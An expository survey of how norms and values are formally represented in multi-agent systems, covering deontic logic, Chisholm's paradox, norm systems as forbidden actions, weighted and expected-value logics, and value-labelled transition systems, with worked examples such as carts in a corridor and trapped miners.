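# How values and norms are formally represented in multi-agent systems

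## What norms, values and agent systems are

A normative multi-agent system is a group of software agents, sometimes with people among them, that has explicit rules, called norms, for what each agent must, may or must not do. Such systems need norms for much the same reason that societies need laws, because their members act independently and interfere with one another, and nobody controls all of them directly. Norms are usually based on values, such as safety or fairness, which people use to judge whether the norms are good. A program can reason about norms or values only if someone first writes them in a formal language. Researchers have proposed several such languages, and each represents some facts about a situation and omits others.

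### Agents, joint actions and transition systems

An agent is anything that chooses its own actions: a program, a robot, a person. Take two robot carts, A and B, at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for one. Each can go or wait. Both choose at the same moment, so what happens next depends on the pair of choices. A combination of this kind, with one action from each agent, is a joint action. From the starting state, q0, there are four:

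| Cart A | Cart B | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| waits | waits | q0: both carts still at their own ends |
| goes | waits | q1: A is through, B is waiting |
| waits | goes | q2: B is through, A is waiting |
| goes | goes | q3: the carts have collided |

The table is a small transition system, a model of states of the world and the actions that lead from one to another. Cart A cannot guarantee reaching q1 on its own, because going leads to q1 or q3 depending on what B does, so models of several agents label each transition with a joint action.

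In *States, Goals and Values*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a fuller version, the action-based alternating transition system. It lists the states (one of them initial), the agents and each agent's actions. One function specifies the states in which each action is possible, and another takes a state and a joint action and returns the next state. The system also includes a set of simple propositions and specifies which are true in each state. In the corridor example, "there has been a collision" is true only in q3.

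Some purposes don't require modelling the agents. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) defines a transition system only by its states, the transitions between them, an initial state and the propositions true in each state. A path is a sequence of states in which each leads to the next, and it represents one possible history. The sequence q0, q0, q1 is the history in which both carts wait for a round and then A goes. The paper has to evaluate norms on paths because its norms have deadlines, and a single state doesn't show whether B let A through within two rounds.

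### Norms and their three operators

A norm states that an action or state is obligatory, permitted or forbidden for some agents under given conditions. Obligation, permission and prohibition are the three deontic operators. The most compact notation in common use applies an operator to an addressee and an action. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this notation with border control at an airport, where one candidate norm permits all passengers to cross the border and another obliges visitors to fill in a form.

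That notation has no separate place for a condition. In *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (Viana, Lucena and Alencar, 2021), a norm has an activation condition, an expiration condition, the states it regulates, and rewards and punishments, as well as an addressee and an operator. A norm for the corridor might be that when both carts stand at their ends (activation), cart B (addressee) must (operator) wait until A is through (expiration) or lose its next delivery (punishment).

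Obligations and prohibitions are logically interchangeable, since forbidding something amounts to requiring its absence. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) notes this but keeps both forms because each suits a different sort of rule. A prohibition such as "Don't empty the apple orchard" protects a condition at all times, while an obligation such as "Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps" sets a task with a deadline. Rules can also have quite specific conditions, such as one in the paper that bars an agent from any cell that contains apples and lies in foreign territory.

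Permission can be weak or strong. An act is weakly permitted when nothing forbids it. A strong permission is one that rule-makers grant explicitly, and *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) treats strong permissions as exceptions to obligations and prohibitions. For example, carts may be banned from a corridor at night, with an exception for the repair cart. The same paper separates regulative norms, which oblige, permit or forbid, from constitutive norms, which define terms such as "safety" within a given system. It also adds a priority relation to settle conflicts.

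### Obligation as truth in every acceptable world

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Georg Henrik von Wright established it as a branch of symbolic logic in 1951, and its benchmark is Standard Deontic Logic, or SDL, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out in detail. SDL starts from one operator, written here as O, and defines the other two from it:

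- O p: it is obligatory that p
- P p, defined as ¬O¬p: it is permitted that p, because its opposite is not obligatory
- F p, defined as O¬p: it is forbidden that p, because its opposite is obligatory

The standard reading uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Relative to any world, some worlds are acceptable (often called ideal), meaning that everything obligatory in the first world holds in them. "It is obligatory that p" is true when p holds in every acceptable world, "it is permitted that p" when p holds in at least one, and "it is forbidden that p" when p holds in none.

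If we treat the four corridor states as worlds, and the acceptable ones from q0 are q0, q1 and q2, then it is obligatory that the carts do not collide. It is permitted that A gets through, because A does so in q1, but it is not obligatory, because A is still waiting in q2.

Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds two axioms and a rule to propositional logic. The first axiom, O(p → q) → (O p → O q), means that if p → q and p are both obligatory, so is q. The rule makes every theorem obligatory. It seems odd to have a duty to bring about a tautology, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rule as mostly a technical convenience. The second axiom, O p → ¬O¬p, matters most for systems of agents because it rules out conflicting obligations.

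In the possible-worlds picture, this second axiom corresponds to seriality, the condition that from every world, at least one world is acceptable. Seriality prevents p and not-p from both being obligatory, because at least one acceptable world would then have to contain both, which is a contradiction. If no world were acceptable, every statement would vacuously hold in all acceptable worlds, so everything would be obligatory along with its opposite.

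Real rulebooks may not satisfy this assumption. One page of a depot's rules may require A to go at noon while another requires it to wait. In SDL these rules are simply inconsistent, so the logic cannot describe an agent that really is under both duties. SDL also cannot adequately represent contrary-to-duty obligations, which specify what an agent must do once it has broken another obligation.

The word "ideal" is also too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, the semantics sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones but does not rank them further. A corridor in which nobody ever moves is therefore as "ideal" as one in which a delivery gets done.

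### Values, and how they differ from norms, goals and preferences

Formal work on values borrows heavily from social psychology, above all from Shalom Schwartz. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) describes six features of values: they are beliefs tied to emotion; they refer to desirable goals; they transcend specific actions and situations; they serve as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events; they are ranked by importance; and the relative importance of the relevant values guides action. His theory names ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security.

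The third feature separates values from norms. Honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, while a norm concerns a particular kind of act on a particular kind of occasion. This difference affects survey design, as Schwartz (2023) shows in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* with a four-item questionnaire that classes people as materialists or post-materialists. When researchers replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. Because the items were tied to a situation, the answers reflected the state of the economy as well as people's values.

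The last two features explain why formal models need more than a list of values. In Schwartz's example, going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Whether a person goes depends partly on how much each of these values matters to them. A set of values together with an ordering or weighting by importance is a value system.

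A program cannot directly check an abstract value such as fairness. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, worked with users of an app that neighbours use to ask one another for help. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant that nobody should ask for more help than they offer. A community that supports older people found this unsuitable because its older members mostly ask for help. For that community, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The two communities would therefore have written different norms for the same value.

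*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) distinguishes values, which orient preferences, from norms, which define expected conduct in specific contexts, and from moral judgments, which determine which of those expectations count as right or wrong. Agents can obey or break norms, while their actions can promote or undermine values.

Goals are harder to separate from values, partly because Schwartz defines values as desirable goals. Computer scientists use "goal" more narrowly, for a condition that is either true or false in a given state. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of someone who walks into a bar on a hot day and is asked what they want. "To increase my happiness" is a value, "to slake my thirst" is a goal, and "a pint of lager" is one specific way of meeting that goal. The goal is met once the thirst is gone, but happiness remains a reason for later actions.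 The same goal can also serve different values. In a desert, slaking one's thirst is a matter of survival. A goal in this narrow sense can be to make something true, make something false, keep something true or keep something false.

A preference compares alternatives, and a value supplies a ground for comparing them. The two are most alike in *Social Practices* (2022), which models each value as a partial order on possible worlds. An action promotes a value if it leads to a world that ranks higher in that value's order. Taking the children to school by bike promotes sustainability and driving them demotes it, though driving may promote safety. Each value gives its own ranking of the same outcomes, and no single ranking determines what the parent prefers overall. The values themselves can also be ranked, for example sustainability against safety. The literature uses "preference" for both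 rankings of outcomes and rankings of values, so readers have to check which one an author means.

### Three meanings of "binary"

Papers on norms and values often contrast "binary" representations with graded ones, but the word covers three separate things.

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, observe that once an obligation or prohibition applies and the relevant facts are known, conduct either complies with it or violates it. The verdict has two outcomes, even though there are three operators (obligation, prohibition and permission). It may also depend on a convention for acts the rules don't cover. If a corridor's rules never mention reversing, a cart that reverses complies under the default that whatever is not forbidden is acceptable, but fails if only expressly permitted or obligatory acts are. Sileno and Zurek contrast norms with values, which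 conduct can promote or undermine to different degrees.

The second is a record of whether a norm promotes a value. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues assign to each norm the set of values it supports. In their airport example, free passage supports "free movement of persons", while each of the four norms about passports and forms supports "safety". The record doesn't show how much a norm supports a value, so making every passenger fill in a form is recorded the same way as making only the locals do so, although the first presumably improves safety more. It also can't show that the forms hinder free movement, because it lists only the values a norm supports.

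The third is the promotion label, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon attach to a move from one state to another for each value. The label is + if the move promotes the value, – if it demotes it and = if it leaves it unaffected. It is binary only in the loose sense that it gives a direction and no amount. With two values, labels allow nine combinations for a move, while the airport record allows three entries for a norm (either value or both), since Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues require at least one. An objection to one of these representations therefore need not apply to the others. For example, it is fair to object that the airport record ignores harm, but promotion labels do record it, with the – mark.

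### What it means to be more expressive

The expressiveness of a representation consists in the differences between situations that it is able to record. One representation is more expressive than another if it separates every pair of situations that the other separates, and at least one pair besides. Degrees of promotion are more expressive than promotion labels in this sense. Anyone with the number –0.1 or –0.9 can recover the mark – by looking at the sign, but nobody who has only the mark can recover the number. (Software engineers sometimes use the word for something coarser: Viana and colleagues compare modelling languages by whether they have any construct for norms at all, and find that several have none.)

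Some pairs of representations cannot be ranked this way, because each records a difference that the other does not. For example, a compliance verdict distinguishes a cart that jumps the queue from one that waits its turn and then goes, even if both moves get a + for speed. It does not distinguish a cart that goes from one that dawdles if both comply, but the speed label does.

Instead of sorting worlds into two classes, as SDL does, one can rank them from better to worse and call p obligatory when it holds in all the best ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this ordering yields exactly the same logic. The ranking distinguishes slightly bad worlds from much worse ones, but a formula whose only deontic operator is O cannot express that difference, because O depends only on the best worlds. Richer deontic languages, such as those with operators for conditional obligation,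 can use the lower ranks.

A more expressive representation is not always better, because someone has to supply the additional information and reasoning with it usually takes more work. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* uses conditional norms with deadlines and sanctions because they are a reasonable compromise between expressiveness and ease of reasoning.

How much a simplification matters depends on what the agent will have to do later. Sileno and Zurek describe an agent that scores its available actions and picks the highest, and note that one can recast it, "lossily", as an agent under an obligation to take the best action. If the scores are 9, 8 and 1, both agents choose the first action, and an observer could not tell them apart. But if a blocked corridor rules out the first action, the second agent has no basis for preferring the 8 to the 1, because both actions simply violate its obligation.

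## Obligations represented without explicit values

A designer who writes only norms can avoid hard questions such as what each agent wants and what the community cares about most. Much of the research on rules for software agents takes this approach, and several methods represent obligations without naming any value. The simplest lists the actions that agents may not perform in each state. Deontic logicians ranked whole worlds from better to worse and derived obligations from the ranking. Two logics from 2026 attach numbers to worlds or to norms.

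### Norms as forbidden actions

*Big, but not unruly* (Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak, 2014) defines a norm system as a function η that takes a state and an agent and returns the set of actions the agent may not perform in that state. In the corridor with its two carts, a rule that gives A priority would set η(q0, B) = {go} and return the empty set everywhere else. The rule deletes every joint action in which B goes from q0, so the carts can no longer collide on the first move.

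Every agent must keep at least one legal action in every state. Otherwise a designer could prevent collisions by forbidding both carts to go or to wait, which would leave the model with no next state. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, forbid joint actions instead of individual ones, and require that some joint action remain. Unlike η, their version can forbid just the pair of actions in which both carts go, without deciding which cart must give way. But neither cart can tell from its own choice alone whether it is complying.

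A norm of this kind can solve a coordination problem. In an example from Pedersen and colleagues, each agent must choose one of two tasks. Task 1 succeeds if 80 to 90 percent of the agents work on it, and task 2 succeeds if 20 to 60 percent do, so both succeed only at a split of exactly 80 to 20. Suppose that 60 percent of the agents can coordinate with one another and can see what the other 40 percent, the outsiders, are doing. If the outsiders all choose task 2, task 1 cannot succeed, because at most 60 percent of the agents are left for it. Forbidding a fixed half of the outsiders, a fifth of all agents, to work on task 2 is enough to solve the problem. At most 20 percent of all agents can then be outsiders on task 2, so the coordinating majority can always bring the split to 80 to 20.

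The same example shows why it helps to let η treat agents differently. If the norm also forbids another tenth of the agents to work on task 1, the majority can choose which of the two tasks succeeds, whatever the remaining agents do. Pedersen and colleagues point out that no norm forbidding the same actions to everyone can achieve this when only those 30 percent comply. They model partial compliance by restricting η to a group, so that the set of forbidden actions is empty for agents outside it. A program can then check what any group could bring about if only certain agents obeyed. The checking time grows polynomially with the number of agents if the number of actions is fixed and outcomes depend only on how many agents choose each action.

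An agent still needs a way to choose among its legal actions. In *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* (Odelstad and Boman, 2018), it picks the act whose outcome it most prefers among those the norms permit. The example is a team of robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid, each trying to gather as much as it can per unit of time. The norms concern how far the nine-square zones around two robots may overlap, not the waste. For instance, a robot may always move so that the zones do not overlap, but may never move so that they overlap on all nine squares, which would put both robots on one square.

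This division of labour is probably the best argument for representing norms alone. A robot that collected samples or delivered parts could join the team under the same rules, and whoever wrote the rules would not need to know its purpose. This matters in open systems, where programs from different makers come and go and nobody has access to everyone's preferences.

### Preventing violations and punishing them

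A designer can either make unacceptable behaviour impossible or penalise it. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* calls these regimentation and sanctioning. Regimentation removes the violating paths from the transition system. Sanctioning keeps those paths but attaches a penalty to them, so the agents keep their autonomy and some may choose to violate the norm and accept the penalty.

The paper's conditional norms have deadlines and sanctions. A norm comes into force when a state satisfies its condition, and it lapses once an agent has obeyed or violated it or the deadline has arrived. A regimented norm is represented by the set of paths that violate it, and a sanctioned norm by that set together with the penalty.

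One set of norms is a relaxation of another if the paths that violate it are a proper subset of those that violate the other. For example, a 10-kilometre road might have a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000, in a system whose designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. A law-abiding car needs 40 minutes, so it cannot meet that objective. The designer could relax the norm by applying the limit only in heavy traffic, raising it to 20 km/h, or ending it at the halfway point. The designer could also keep the limit and cut the fine to €5. The same paths would still violate the norm, so this option relies on more drivers breaking it.

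A single norm that fines cars for exceeding 15 km/h imposes the same fine at 16 km/h as at 60. But a designer can add a second norm with a larger fine for exceeding 30 km/h. A system of norms can therefore represent degrees of misconduct as finely as the designer chooses. The fines reflect how strongly the designer wants to discourage each act, which may not match how bad the act is.

Some revisions neither relax nor strengthen a norm. Suppose two cars meet at opposite ends of a narrowed road and the rule is that car 1 moves while car 2 waits. Swapping their roles produces new violations and removes old ones, so neither rule's set of violations contains the other's. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* gives a reason for this kind of change. The original rule works in light traffic, but when many cars arrive from car 1's side, the queue at the other end keeps growing.

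### When the same state needs different rules

A rule that gives car 1 priority is static, meaning it forbids the same actions whenever the same state recurs. Huang and colleagues prove that static norm systems are sometimes not enough. Their proof uses a producer that can serve one consumer at a time and two consumers that want what it makes. Each consumer makes a new request after being served. The designer's two objectives are that whenever a consumer has made a request, the producer can eventually serve it, and that the producer is certain to do so.

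Consider the state in which both consumers are waiting. A static system can do only three things there:

- If it forbids serving consumer 1, that consumer waits forever, because the same state keeps recurring with the same rule.
- If it forbids serving consumer 2, then consumer 2 waits forever.
- If it forbids neither, each consumer might be served, but nothing stops the producer from choosing the same one every time.

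Forbidding both would leave the producer with no legal way to serve anyone. So no static system meets both objectives.

A dynamic norm system adds memory. It has a set of norm states, one of them initial, and a function that updates the norm state as the environment changes. Its prohibitions depend on both the environment state and the norm state. In the producer's case, the norm state can be a counter showing whose turn it is, or a queue of consumers in the order they asked. Huang and colleagues show that both designs meet both objectives. An equivalent rule for the two carts would be that the cart that went last time now waits.

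Memory makes it harder to decide whether a suitable norm system exists. For static systems the problem is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed system quickly, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time. For dynamic systems the problem is EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the system and the objective, and the norm system may need exponentially many states. Agents that join later also have to work out which norm state is in force. A computer can check in polynomial time whether a newcomer will eventually find out no matter what it does. Checking whether the newcomer could find out by choosing the right actions is harder (PSPACE-complete).

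Norms can also change because someone outside the system changes them. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) builds a logic with operators that grant actions to agents and revoke them. In its example, two robots carry an oxygen tank around a ring of three areas: a salon, a warm balcony and the room of Bob, who needs the tank. The tank moves only if both robots go the same way, and one of them can go only left, so they must cross the balcony to get from the salon to Bob. Granting that robot the action "right" lets them reach him in one step. Revoking "left" from the other robot everywhere except in Bob's room then keeps the tank off the balcony until they have delivered it.

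The logic includes the earlier approach as a special case. Galimullin and colleagues prove that revocations can reproduce norm systems that list forbidden actions state by state, provided every state has its own label, and systems that attach a condition to each allowed action. They keep the requirement that every agent has at least one available action, so a revocation that would leave an agent with none has no effect on that agent. Checking a formula of the logic takes polynomial time, and finding a sufficiently small change that achieves a goal is NP-complete.

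### Chisholm's puzzle

All these systems sort behaviour into what is allowed and what is not. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published an example in which two classes are not enough. It concerns a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies because somebody has broken another obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives its four sentences and their most natural translation into standard deontic logic, with g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming":

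- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: O g
- It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t)
- If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O¬t
- Jones doesn't go: ¬g

These sentences are inconsistent in standard deontic logic, even though they could all be true of a real person and none seems to follow from the others. The axiom that distributes O over a conditional lets us derive O t from O(g → t) and O g, so Jones ought to tell them. Modus ponens on ¬g → O¬t and ¬g gives O¬t, so he ought not to tell them. Together, these conclusions contradict the axiom that rules out conflicting obligations.

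The translation applies O to the whole of one conditional but only to the second half of the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that giving both conditionals the same form doesn't help, because one of the four sentences then becomes redundant. If O governs the whole conditional in both cases, the rule for a Jones who stays at home becomes O(¬g → ¬t). This already follows from O g, because Jones goes in every acceptable world, so any statement about what happens if he doesn't go is vacuously true there. O(¬g → t) holds for the same reason, so the formula gives him no guidance. If O governs only the second half in both cases, the rule about telling becomes g → O t, which follows from the bare fact that he doesn't go.

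Another option is to drop the axiom that rules out conflicting obligations. This removes the contradiction, but Jones still has a duty to tell his neighbours and a duty not to, and one such conflict makes everything obligatory and everything forbidden in any logic of this family (the "normal" modal logics). The logic also derives O(g ∧ ¬t) from O g and O¬t, so Jones ought to go without telling them, which nobody would conclude from the original story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same effect in a version about a broken promise, where the logic implies that you ought to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it.

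The problem arises because the model only divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable. Jones goes in all the acceptable ones. Staying at home without announcing a visit and staying at home after announcing one are both unacceptable, and the model cannot represent the second as worse.

### Obligation as truth in the best available worlds

The logician Bengt Hansson proposed a remedy in 1969, and David Lewis and others developed it. Obligation becomes dyadic, which means it takes two arguments, and O(q | p) is read as "q is obligatory given p". *Dyadic Obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, 2024) gives the standard definitions. A preference model consists of a set of worlds, a relation that holds when one world is better than another, and a record of which propositions are true in each world. A world where p is true is one of the best p-worlds if no other world where p is true is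 better. O(q | p) is true when q holds in all the best p-worlds.

For Jones there are four kinds of world, and the following ranking fits the story:

| Rank | Does Jones go? | Does he tell them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 (worst) | no | yes |

In the best world overall, Jones goes, so he ought to go. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, so given that he goes, he ought to tell them. In the best world where he stays at home, he doesn't tell them, so given that he stays at home, he ought not to tell them. If he actually stays at home, this doesn't contradict any of these obligations, because it only means that the real world has rank 3 or 4.

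None of the sentences is redundant either. Swapping ranks 3 and 4 makes only the rule about keeping quiet false, swapping ranks 1 and 2 makes only the rule about telling false, and moving rank 3 to the top makes only the obligation to go false. The ranking also settles whether an unannounced visit is better than no visit. Chisholm's sentences leave this open, since they would all still be true if ranks 2 and 3 were swapped.

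The solution depends on giving up two forms of inference, as Ciabattoni and colleagues explain. One is strengthening of the antecedent, the step from O(q | p) to O(q | p and r). Giving it up is useful, because it leaves room for exceptions. A cart may have a duty to wait given that the corridor is busy, and no such duty given that the corridor is busy and the cart is carrying blood for an operation. (They regard this as a minimal account of exceptions, and agree with critics that a fuller one would also need to rank worlds by how normal they are.)

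The other is factual detachment, the step from O(q | p) and p to O q. Its loss is more awkward. Jones has stayed at home, and given that he stays at home he ought to keep quiet, but it doesn't follow in this logic that he has an unconditional obligation to keep quiet. His only unconditional obligations are those of the best world, where he goes and tells them. An agent acting in the actual world needs another principle to determine which condition to use.

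José Carmo and Andrew Jones address Chisholm's paradox by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. In the promise version described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you ideally ought to keep your promise and not apologise, but once it is settled that you won't keep it, you actually ought to apologise. Critics reply that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. *On Chisholm's paradox* reports a proposal that strengthens the "if" in the conditionals instead of using dyadic obligation. The paper concludes that our duties depend on the best world we can "get to" from this one, not on what happens in a perfect world. This fits Hansson's approach quite well. Saint Croix and Thomason doubt that there is any single solution because they think the example raises several separate problems, including how to formalise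 conditional oughts and how unconditional oughts depend on context.

Logicians also differ over what properties the ranking must have. *LEGO-like Small-Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics* (2024) describes the systems Lennart Åqvist built on Hansson's idea. System E places no restrictions on the ranking, so worlds can be incomparable or form circles. System F adds enough to rule out contradictory obligations, and system G requires every two worlds to be comparable. F and G rely on what *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) calls Lewis's limit assumption, which excludes sets of worlds with no best element. If for every p-world there were a better p-world, there would be no best p-worlds, and everything would be obligatory given p, as in the simpler picture when no world is acceptable.

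The meaning of "best" also matters. Calling a world best can mean that no other world is better, or that it is at least as good as every other world. If two worlds are incomparable and no world is better than either, both are best in the first sense and neither is in the second. Worlds can easily be incomparable when each is better in a different respect.

Ciabattoni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a formula of system E is valid is a co-NP problem, so reasoning with the ranking has the same complexity as reasoning in ordinary propositional logic. They also trace the framework to the classical theory of rational choice, in which a person picks the best available option. Deontic logic thus ranked options as better or worse long before anyone in the field attached named values to the ranking.

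### Expected value and the miners' puzzle

An ordering is not always enough to determine what an agent ought to do. Suppose ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, nobody knows which, and water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. All ten miners survive if the rescuers block the right shaft and drown if they block the wrong one. If they block neither, the water spreads over both shafts and only the miner lowest down dies. Most people think the rescuers should block neither.

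Hansson's clause instead makes it obligatory to block a shaft, because the rescuers block one in each of the best worlds, those in which all ten miners survive. Yet neither blocking A nor blocking B is obligatory. The conditional obligations are sensible (given that the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A), but the rescuers don't know which one applies.

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, answers the puzzle with what he calls Deontic Action Model Logic. The idea of treating "ought" as a matter of expected value comes from the linguist Daniel Lassiter. Every world gets a number for its desirability, and the expected deontic value of an action is the average of these numbers over the worlds that the agent considers possible after the action. An agent ought to perform an action under a condition if two things hold: the action is possible and makes the condition true,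 and no available alternative has a higher expected value. In the miners' case a world's desirability is the number of survivors:

| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

So the rescuers ought to block neither. But if blocking neither saved only four miners, the worlds would be ranked in the same order, with ten survivors best and none worst, while the averages would be 5, 5 and 4, and blocking neither would no longer be the right choice. A logic that represents only the ranking therefore cannot distinguish these two situations, even though they call for different actions.

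In the altered case, blocking A and blocking B would tie for first place. Oddly, the rescuers would then be obliged to block A and also obliged to block B, even though they have sandbags for only one. Cignarale accepts this, noting that deontic logics often produce multiple and even conflicting obligations, and sets aside the question of how to resolve them. It would perhaps be more natural to say that the rescuers must block one of the two but may choose which.

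The logic covers several agents who know different things. In another of Cignarale's examples, Alice has to choose a drug for a patient. The first drug almost always works, but never for people with a certain allergy. The second works 40 percent of the time for everyone. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so she gives the first drug an expected value of 50, the average of 100 and 0. This is higher than the second drug's 40, so she ought to use the first. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Alice knew this too, the first drug's value would drop to 0, and she ought to choose the second. It follows in the logic that Bethany ought to tell her.

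The logic makes some substantial simplifications. It treats all the worlds that an agent considers possible as equally likely, and it assumes that all agents agree on how desirable each world is. If the rescuers were 95 percent sure that the miners were in A, blocking A would save 9.5 miners on average, more than blocking neither would, but the logic cannot represent that probability. Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities and values that differ between agents to future work.

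### Adding up weighted violations

Someone has to supply a number for every world before an agent can take averages. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) instead assigns numbers to norms, which are usually far fewer than worlds. "Doxastic" means that the logic deals with belief. Each norm has a condition, a positive whole number as its weight, and an atomic proposition that it makes obligatory or forbidden. The agent chooses the decision with the smallest total weight of violated norms.

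This logic supports factual detachment, meaning that when a norm's condition is true, the corresponding unconditional obligation holds. The logic also remains consistent when an act is both obligatory and forbidden, which suits a machine that must act even when its rules conflict.

Suppose that an emergency vehicle is approaching a self-driving car from behind. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right if an emergency vehicle approaches. Another, with weight 2, forbids moving right if there is a cyclist on that side. The costs are:

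| Decision | Cyclist present | No cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 |

With full knowledge, the car should move right exactly when there is no cyclist. If the car cannot tell, Engesser and Ciabattoni compare the worst cases, which are 2 for moving and 1 for not moving, so the car should stay where it is. They reject averaging, which would give a tie at 1 here, because the possible situations need not be equally likely. In the miners' puzzle, both methods recommend blocking neither shaft. But if blocking neither saved only four people, averaging would favour blocking one shaft, while the worst case would still favour blocking neither.

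The car can thus make the best choice given its beliefs and still do worse than it could have if it had known the facts. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that this gap disappears if the agent's beliefs are true and the norms are local, which chiefly means that the norms' conditions refer to the agent's own beliefs. The car's norms are easy to make local. One would require the car to move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and the other would forbid it to move right if it cannot rule out a cyclist. The two can never apply together, so their relative weights no longer matter.

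For local norms, a computer can find the best decision with existing software for weighted partial MaxSAT. A problem of this type asks for an assignment of true or false to a set of variables. Some requirements are hard, and the assignment must meet them all. Others are soft, each with a weight, and the aim is to keep the total weight of the unmet ones as low as possible. The translation has three steps:

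1. Every decision becomes a variable, such as r for "move right", and the limits on what the agent can decide become hard requirements.
2. Every norm gets a variable z, with a hard requirement that z be true exactly when the agent violates the norm. The agent's beliefs are fixed, so they drop out, and the violation depends only on the decision.
3. For every norm there is a soft requirement that z be false, with the norm's weight.

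When the car is unsure about the cyclist, the duty to move right doesn't apply, so the car cannot violate it. The car violates the prohibition exactly when r is true. Making r false meets both soft requirements, so the car stays put. The translation takes polynomial time. MaxSAT problems can be hard in the worst case, though solvers for them are mature. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet tested how well the method scales.

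Weights also handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose Jones's duty to go has a weight of 3, and his duties to tell his neighbours if he goes and to keep quiet if he doesn't each have a weight of 1. The four worlds, in the order in which the earlier table ranked them, then have penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 4. The weighted norms therefore produce the ranking that Hansson's model had to assume. With any positive weights, staying at home after announcing a visit has a higher penalty than staying at home quietly, because it breaks one more norm. The weights also determine whether an unannounced visit is better than staying at home quietly, which Chisholm's sentences left open. It is better if the duty to go weighs more than the duty to tell, and worse if it weighs less.

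### The missing reasons

It can be hard to tell which values the weights reflect. In the miners' puzzle, the desirability of a world is the number of survivors, so the value at stake is easy to guess. In the car's case, the weights are 2 and 1. The 2 presumably reflects the cyclist's safety and the 1 the need to get help to someone quickly, but a designer who cared only about avoiding lawsuits might have picked the same numbers. A ranking of worlds has the same problem, because it can place one world above another but does not record whether the first is safer, fairer or merely faster.

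Leaving out the values makes no difference as long as the agent only has to choose among situations that the ranking or weights already cover, but it matters when something changes. Suppose a city decides that emergency response should count for more. If each norm came with the values it serves, a program could find the affected norms and adjust them. With only weights, someone has to go through the norms one by one and remember what each was for. Adding a norm raises a similar problem, because no one can work out its weight from the existing ones.

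Designers of norm systems already rely on such information, even when their formal language does not represent it. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* assumes that whoever revises the norms knows the rationale behind each one and how it relates to the system's objectives. In the case of Bob's oxygen tank, the robots had to keep off the balcony because it was warm. The revocation specifies only a robot, an action and the places where the robot may not perform it. If someone shades and cools the balcony, the ban stays in force even though the reason for it is gone.

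## Values as marks on actions: promoted, demoted or unaffected

Someone who bans robots from a warm balcony can preserve the reason for the ban by recording how crossing the balcony affects safety. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, developed a method for this. They label each move between states as promoting (+), demoting (–) or not affecting (=) each value, and an agent argues from these labels about what to do. If the arguments conflict, the agent uses its ranking of the values to choose between them.

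### A transition system with values

The marks belong to an extended version of the action-based alternating transition system, the kind of model that described the two carts in their corridor. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, adopted this model to cover situations in which the effect of one agent's action depends partly on what another agent chooses. The extended version, AATS+V for short, has two further components:

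- V, a finite, non-empty set of values
- δ, a function that takes a state, the state that follows it and a value, and returns +, – or =

In symbols, δ : Q × Q × V → {+, –, =}, where Q is the set of states. A designer who cares about progress and safety might label the moves from the carts' starting state like this:

| Joint action | Next state | Progress | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| both wait | q0 | = | = |
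| A goes, B waits | q1 | + | = |
| B goes, A waits | q2 | + | = |
| both go | q3 (collision) | = | – |

The labels describe moves between states because promoting a value means changing something. As Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out, reaching a state where you have $100 promotes wealth only if you had less before.

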